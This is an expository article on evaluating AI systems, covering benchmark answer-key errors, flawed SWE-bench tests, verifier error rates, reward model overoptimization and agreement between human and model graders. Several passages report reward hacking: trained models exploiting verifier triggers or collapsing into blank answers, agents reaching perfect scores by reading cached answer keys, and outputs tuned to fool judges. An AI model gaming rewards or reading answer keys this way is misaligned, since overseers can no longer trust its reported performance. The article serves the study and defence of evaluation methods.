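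Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a model can answer 80% of the other 950. The organizers discard every question on which the model's answer matches the key. That removes 760 questions with correct keys and leaves 190. But nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain, because a model that gives the true answer doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

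Some official answers in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam seem to be wrong. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports an audit by the research organization FutureHouse of 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to how the organizers selected questions. The 30% figure is rough because published papers can also be wrong and FutureHouse relied partly on an AI agent.

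The makers of the exam have since cleaned it up and reduced it to 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, under the name HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing HLE-Diamond scores with those from the test it ran earlier. The earlier test used 2,158 text-only questions from the full exam, while HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images.

The most detailed evidence on how much benchmark errors can matter comes from physics. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review questions from six benchmarks in their own specialties. They attributed 194 errors to the questions or stored answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One faulty question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions it used, and the two results differ by a factor of four.

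On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the experts' review. But the experts reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and they cut the test from 202 questions to 116. The original score equals full credit on about 95.5 questions, which is 82% of 116, so the deletions could account for the whole increase without any new correct answers. The higher score is therefore only as trustworthy as the experts' judgment that the 86 deleted questions were faulty.

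Another benchmark in the same study, on condensed matter theory, mostly avoids this difficulty. The physicists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and deleted only one. The same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method.

In TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong because the reference solutions contained subtle errors. The experts who had contributed those problems found the errors when the team went back to them, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution every time.

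The corrections are good evidence of the model's skill, but they were prompted by disagreements between Astra and the expert, so an error the two shared would not have been reviewed. Shared errors are plausible because some of the experts had used AI tools. A team can reduce the risk of missing them by also rechecking a random sample of the answers on which the model and the key agree.

### When the tests are wrong

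Executable tests can be wrong in the same way as stored answers. SWE-bench Verified was made to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a new audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

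In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation. For example, a task for the code-checking tool Pylint has tests that import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

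The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. If every task outside the audit is sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, are flawed. This is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI previously estimated.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97% as of September 1, 2026. The model with that score failed 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. It may have guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but an obvious explanation for others is that it had memorized the original fixes. Scores this high are therefore poor evidence of which model is the better programmer.

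OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The company now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, because people who write tests for an ordinary code change only mean to check that change.

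### Choosing models on the same test

A benchmark with perfect questions and answers can still overstate a model's accuracy if developers use it to decide which version to keep. A developer might test 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on 500 questions each and keep the one with the highest score. If luck affected each version independently, the winner would score about 83% on average, although it is no better than the others. In practice the score is inflated by less, because versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Scores can also become inflated across an industry, more slowly, when developers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark.

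It is hard to tell from scores alone how much of this has occurred. OpenAI notes that leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Real progress would produce such a rise, but so would exposure to the answers or repeated tuning to the test's peculiarities.

Selection can also lower a score. A problem stayed in the hard subset of CritPt if any of the seven models failed it at least once in five attempts, so one chance failure in 35 attempts was enough to keep it there. Scoring the seven models on the subset with those same attempts would therefore underestimate them slightly, and using new attempts would correct this.

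The standard remedy, as with validation loss, is to make everyday decisions with one set of questions and save another for the end. Outside testers can also keep their questions private, so that developers can't run them hundreds of times. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave such held-out tests more weight in its index and said it did so to prevent gaming.

### Passing tests and writing code worth merging

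A benchmark score can be precise and free of errors and still measure something other than the ability it is named for. SWE-bench Verified is meant to measure whether a model can fix real software problems, but it records whether the changed code passes a set of tests. Project maintainers also care whether a change is readable, fits the rest of the code and handles cases the tests miss.

METR (2026) paid four active maintainers, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, to review changes that its automated grader had accepted, and found that many would not be merged into the project's main code. Tests can also check too little to show even that the code works. OpenAI's human reviewers judged that incomplete fixes could pass in 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

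FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, is designed to measure whether a maintainer would merge the change. Cognition built its 132 tasks with maintainers of open-source projects. When Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, it grades each attempt using hidden tests and a list of criteria, some of which are blocking. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion or if the model looked up the solution. Other attempts receive a weighted score.

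This is closer to what a software team wants to know. But a model grader judges whether some of the criteria are met, so part of the score no longer depends on facts that a program can check. The score is also still a prediction of what maintainers would do, since no maintainer reviews each new attempt.

The mismatch can also lower a model's score. Artificial Analysis grades models that can't accept images on all 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond and gives them only the text of the 272 image questions. Such a model could know as much chemistry as other models and still score far lower. Designers usually address such problems by reporting parts of a test separately and comparing scores with outside evidence of the ability, such as METR's reviews.

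### Comparing models question by question

Known answers allow a much sharper comparison than two separate scores do. Suppose an old model gets 80% on 500 questions and a new one gets 83%. Each score has a margin of more than 3 points, so the gap looks like noise. But both models answered the same questions. Let *b* be the number that only the new model got right and *c* the number that only the old one got right. The difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

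SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

If a new model correctly answers 25 questions that the old model missed on a 500-question benchmark, and misses 10 that the old model got right, the difference is 3 points plus or minus 2.3, so it is probably real. If the new model gains 75 questions and loses 60, the difference is still 3 points, but the margin is 4.5, so it could be due to chance.

Small differences on a small test call for caution because they may be due to chance. Chandra and colleagues found that, with web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, so the difference comes from three problems. If the two agents were equally good and differed on three problems, the same agent would solve all three one time in four. Without web access, each solved 46.

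A developer can also rerun the same questions after every change to a model, which programmers call a regression test. It doesn't matter much whether the questions represent a wider population, because the developer wants to know whether these tasks still work. The rest of the setup has to stay the same, though. When Epoch AI upgraded its testing software and raised its token limits in February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified improved significantly. Epoch gave the new setup its own version number and retested key models.

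Known answers are perhaps most useful for studying individual mistakes. One TheoPhysEval problem is set in four dimensions, but two weaker agents copied a paper's formulas, which hold only in five. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing. One asked for the sum of three numbers. In all four attempts, the model found the right numbers (48, 16 and 128) and then added their reciprocals. An average score would count this error the same as not knowing any physics, but a developer would fix the two very differently.

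### Tasks chosen because they are easy to grade

All of this depends on tasks with definite answers, and designers select for that property. Chandra and colleagues point out that quantum field theory naturally produces hard calculations with checkable answers, whereas such problems are harder to construct in other fields of physics. Their benchmark has seven problems in quantum field theory and two in particle physics.

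The selection also affects which part of a job the benchmark covers. In the researchers' account, a physicist first needs a theory, then a good question about it, then a way to turn that question into a calculation. A problem with a checkable answer exists only at that late stage. Agents now do the calculations about as well as world experts, but in the researchers' experience they are worse at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to a more tractable problem when the original is too hard. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions, and a benchmark of finished problems can't test them because someone made those choices before the model starts.

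Ansari and colleagues saw a similar gap between questions with known answers and open problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 90% on most of their corrected benchmarks. They also gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. As of September 2026, the agents had not fully solved any of the physics problems.

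## What happens when the measure becomes the training reward?

Unlike a benchmark score, a training reward changes the model, because reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more likely, including those that were rewarded by mistake.

Suppose a grader judges every response correctly except blank ones, which it always passes. If a model answers half of its questions correctly and leaves 1% blank, it scores 51% instead of 50%, which hardly matters to a developer who only reads the score. But if the developer trains the model on the score, a blank response gets a reward of 1 every time, while an attempted answer gets about 0.5 on average. Training therefore favors blanks, and the model could end up leaving every question blank and scoring 100%. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

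The same thing can happen without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a loop in which one model rewrote the instructions for a second model, the judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. The software kept whichever instructions brought the ratings closest to the reference scores. At one point the rewriting model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for every one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software kept the placeholder as the best version.

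### Reward models

When no program can check a response, developers often train a reward model. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model then learns to give each response a number, *r*, that predicts these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The loss is −ln of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 if they chose the other one.

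The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 doesn't by itself indicate a good answer.

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Noise in the preferences limits how high this accuracy can go. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores and drew 300,000 random preferences from them with the Bradley–Terry formula. In 33.6% of the pairs, the drawn preference favored the response with the lower true score. Even a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would have agreed with only 66.4% of these preferences.

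### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier can pass a wrong response or fail a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these errors and found that the kind of error depends largely on what the verifier checks and who built it.

Programs that compare a math answer with a stored one mostly err by rejecting correct answers. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these errors came from language, formatting or notation. Results also depend heavily on the settings. Four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the stored ones.

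Code tests tend to err the other way, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. In one study, an automated attacker searched for patches known to be incorrect that still passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. OpenAI's audit of that benchmark mostly found tests that were too strict, so the benchmark both accepts incorrect patches and rejects correct ones.

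Language models used as verifiers often accept responses they should reject. Some accept a response that is just a colon. Llama-3-70B accepted generic openings and single symbols like this 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

To compare verifiers, let *a* be the chance that a verifier passes a wrong response and *b* the chance that it fails a right one. A right response earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the average advantage of being right is

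*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

Gupta and Joshi's survey gives error rates for these three verifiers, two of them measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Verifier | Passes a wrong answer | Fails a right answer | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

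The figures for AceMath come from tests with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

### What the errors do to training

If errors occur at random, theory predicts that a low *J* slows learning without changing its direction. At *J* = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 it favors wrong answers. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes *J* 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, so the theory doesn't explain every result.

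False passes do somewhat more damage than false failures at the same *J*. In an experiment on code with *J* = 0.3, training reached a score of 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures. It reached 20.8 with clean rewards.

The damage is far worse when the model can learn to trigger a false pass. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers altered a correct checker for arithmetic tasks so that it also passed any response with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the extra reward was too small. The harm depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model produced it before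 training.

This also happens with verifiers nobody has tampered with. After a model was trained with one model grader, 94% of its outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". With another grader, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses like the blank answers in the example above.

Reward hacking is a failure in which the reward rises without the intended improvement. The measure's error rate before training is a poor guide to this risk, because it describes only the outputs the model produces at that point. A feature that triggers scoring errors barely affects the rate if it appears in one response in a thousand, but training can make it appear in most responses.

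Some repeatable errors do not get worse in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program earned the reward by passing the training tests but failed stricter ones. About 48% of the programs were wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%). The rest included acceptable programs that the stricter tests wrongly rejected. The model kept receiving undeserved rewards, but it did not learn to exploit the gaps in the training tests. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, inflated the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.2.

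False failures are less harmful, but they withhold reward from good answers, which slows learning and can lower the final result. In one study, correcting them raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Even a large gain on a benchmark doesn't prove that the reward was informative. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen gained little on AIME 2025, a newer contest. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the test questions leaked into Qwen's training data, since the model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first part of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%.

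### Following the true score during training

To see when optimization goes too far, a researcher needs to know the true quality of many responses at many points in training. Paying people to judge that many responses is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead.

The researchers treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. A smaller language model generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labeled 100,000 of these pairs by marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labeled pairs and kept the other 10,000 for validation. They then selected responses with high proxy scores, or trained a language model to produce them, and measured the gold scores of the same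 responses.

They optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, without changing the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward used to update the weights.

The researchers measured how far each method had moved the responses from the original model's by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula:

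KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *n* = 1,000, the KL divergence is 5.9. The fitted curves use its square root, *d* = √KL, which is 2.4 in this case. If *R* is the gain in gold score, the curves are

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the early benefit of optimization, and β describes how strongly the errors of the proxy eat into it. Setting the slope to zero gives the point where the gold score turns down:

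best-of-*n*: *d* = α/(2β)

reinforcement learning: *d* = e^(α/β − 1)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt, with a gain of 1.25. At 60,000 samples, *d* is 3.16 and the gain has fallen to 1.16. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to stop.

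Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the prediction held. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score could climb further before falling. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

Many developers try to prevent this decline by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao's experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warned that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

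Random noise explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score only 1 point above average. Noise of this kind slows the true score's rise but doesn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, and the proxy could keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words had stopped helping.

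One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the gold model was clearly not a reliable judge of riddles. The experiment shows how proxy scores diverge from one model's scores under optimization, and their divergence from human judgment could follow a different curve.

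### Newer tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the true score, it fit well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore also occurs without an explicit reward model.

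Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues looked for one with a much larger gold model, of 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true gain followed

peak gain = *a* + *b*√(ln *M*)

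where *M* is the number of comparisons and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. This is very slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%, and doubling the data again adds less than 3%. The fit explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm did about as well.

Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the slow growth. Comparisons provide information only about the responses being compared, and the expected best of many random draws rises slowly with the number of draws. Developers should therefore let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule by selecting and reweighting responses, without training a language model on the reward, so it still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

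### Does an accurate reward model train a good model?

Developers want to choose a reward model without doing a full training run with each candidate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this purpose, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A section on ties contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer.

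The best model tested averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter *u*. Some of the labels are model judgments. For the factuality questions, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate.

The benchmark predicts how well a reward model will perform in some uses much better than in others. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark scores. They then used 17 of the reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model in training. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models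 for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the models trained with them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward between the responses a model is likely to write. If those responses all get nearly the same reward, the model improves slowly, even if the rewards rank them correctly. Accuracy measures only the ranking, so Razin and colleagues also measure reward variance, which is how much the rewards vary across the model's own responses. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). By this bound, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

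They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the truth. Three of the reward models they compared were:

| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on responses from a standard dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
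| The true reward with its differences compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the data, training with one of the less accurate models even worked better than training with the true reward.

The table also shows why a benchmark can mislead. The reward model trained on the dataset's responses does better on that dataset but worse on the responses it would have to score in training.

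The compressed reward model is artificial, and the result is about how fast training raises the true reward. Razin and colleagues note that if training goes on long enough, the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may decline. Making the reward model more accurate still helps protect against this.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, go further and argue that some reward errors help. Suppose a model often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes an excellent one. An accurate reward for the mediocre answer can make the model settle on it, whereas a reward that is too low pushes the model to try other answers. The same reasoning applies to partial credit, such as rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes. When Shang and colleagues gave half the reward for meeting each of two constraints,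 the model sometimes learned only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding the model only when it met both constraints could teach it both, provided it occasionally did so at the start.

They used the theory to design a measure of accuracy that ignores ranking errors unlikely to do harm. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models, and it usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so developers still have no reliable substitute for a training run.

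In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. Training with either one raised the reward steadily, but one trained model kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. It might prefer the kinder reply to an upset user because that reply had bullet points, and a model trained on that reward could learn to add bullet points instead of kindness. To test this explanation, Lai and colleagues trained new reward models that earned credit only for a correct choice with a sound reason. These produced better language models than reward models that had earned credit for the choice alone. Another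 language model decided which reasons were sound, though the researchers checked its reliability against human annotators.

### Why the trained model needs a separate grader

A rising reward shows that training is raising the reward, but not necessarily that the model has improved. To check whether it has, the developer needs evidence that training did not use, such as held-out problems with known answers or a trusted grader that did not contribute to the reward.

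Closer study of the training logs generally can't replace this evidence. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect wrong responses that the verifier accepts. A pass looks the same in the log whether or not the response is correct. They propose auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, even partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

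Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers report a trusted reward alongside the training reward. They also recommend measuring the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because those outputs change. In one run that treated the majority answer among a model's own responses as the truth, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

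Held-out cases help only if the system can't access the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading cached answer keys, when their true rate was 68%. The remedy included isolated test environments, frozen held-out cases and a few "canary" cases that no agent can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

A separate grader can share the flaw that the model learned to exploit. Suppose the training grader and the separate grader each mark 10% of wrong answers as correct. If their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong answers get past both, but if they make the same errors, all 10% do. In that second case, comparing the two scores won't reveal the errors.

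Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained models against judges that reason before scoring, and treated another model, the gold judge, as the ground truth. The trained models learned to write responses that also fooled the gold judge. They reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that also relies on a model grader. Adding more graders may not help much, since another study found that nine leading model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

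People can share a flaw too. For example, users approved of the flattering replies from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A second person watching the same video would probably be fooled as well, but a pressure sensor in the ball would show that the hand wasn't gripping it.

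## How reliable are people and models as graders?

A grade can stand in for ground truth only if the grader is usually right, and this needs checking for people as well as models. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, found that few benchmarks report how closely their human graders agree.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

People usually grade in one of three ways. With absolute scores, a grader gives each response a number, such as 7 out of 10. The scores are easy to average, but one person's 7 may be another person's 5.

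In pairwise comparison, graders pick the better of two responses, so they don't need a shared scale. However, the result doesn't show whether either response is good. The number of possible pairs of models grows from 15 for 6 models to 190 for 20.

With a rubric, a grader checks each response against a list of specific criteria, such as "gives the notice period" or "warns against combining the two drugs". Graders can agree more easily on narrow criteria like these than on "How good is this?" But someone has to choose the criteria and their weights, and a response can meet every criterion and still be bad in a way the list doesn't cover.

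### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two graders is the share of items to which they give the same grade. This can be misleading, because graders who mostly give the same grade will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same overall pass rate but handed out passes at random. Here are two invented sets of 100 responses, each graded by the same two people:

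| | Mostly good responses | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass it | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both graders fail it | 5 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each grader passes 90% of the responses, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

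In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the medical benchmark HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 rubric items. They would have agreed on about half of the items by chance, so kappa was only moderate, at 0.51.

Low agreement between people also limits how well an evaluator can test any other grader against them. If two physicians each make independent mistakes on 15% of yes-or-no items, they agree with each other 74.5% of the time, and even a perfect grader would agree with each of them only 85% of the time.

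### Mistakes and real differences of opinion

Two graders may disagree because one was careless, or because a question, such as whether a condolence letter is too formal, has no single right grade. Asking both to look again helps to tell these cases apart, since a careless grader will often correct the grade on a second reading.

*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, had four experts grade 190 items. The experts split two against two on 26 of them, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two graders, was 0.42. On the other 164 items, a model grader agreed with the expert majority 78% of the time. That figure leaves out the items that were hardest for people, so it probably overstates how well the model would do on the full set.

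Some of the disagreement came from confusing instructions. Certain criteria described a mistake, so "pass" meant the mistake was present. Experts and the model grader both agreed less on these criteria. Evaluators can fix this by rewriting the rubric, without replacing any graders.

### Experts grading professional work

One of the most careful studies of expert grading is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations and typically take an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

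The researchers recorded 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert preferred the human's. They measured agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. Agreement averaged 70.8%, which is modest, since a grader who called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%.

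Careful experts could still disagree, because they judged structure, style and appearance as well as accuracy, and competent accountants can differ about how much a badly laid out spreadsheet matters. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Each model received nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all. Averaging this many comparisons partly cancels out individual disagreements, but it doesn't remove preferences the graders share. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on appearance, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. Graders who cared less about layout might have ranked them differently.

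### How a model grader works

An hour of expert time per comparison is too expensive for most evaluations. To use a model instead, the evaluator writes a prompt containing the user's request, one or more responses, and instructions for judging them. The model usually writes some reasoning and then a verdict, which a program extracts.

If the prompt also contains a reference answer, the grader mostly has to decide whether the response says the same thing. Without a reference, it has to work out what a correct response would be.

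The method became popular after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The common claim that model graders agree with people over 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other, comes from these results.

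These numbers exclude every comparison in which either grader declared a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts. Agreement also depended on how different the two models were. It was nearly 100% for very unequal models and about 70% for closely matched ones, which are what a developer compares when choosing between two versions of the same model.

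Model graders compare well with people on many rubrics. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B as a grader on HealthBench, using 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had judged whether a response met a criterion. On a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", the model scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

*sudo L7* (2026) tested newer graders on software engineering work. On individual criteria, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each agreed with an engineer 85% to 86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). When choosing the better of two attempts, Gemini matched the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9. Fifteen pairs are too few to rank the graders with confidence. The agreement on criteria may also be somewhat inflated, because when the models were unanimous, the engineers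 saw the models' verdict before deciding whether to accept it.

### Biases toward format, length and familiar text

A grader's random mistakes mostly make results less precise, but a bias can favor the wrong model no matter how many responses the evaluator tests. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several biases using pairs of responses that should have tied. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the response with a given feature, minus the share in which it chose the other one. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the grader always chose the response with the feature.

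| Grader | Formatted text over plain prose | Longer response over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
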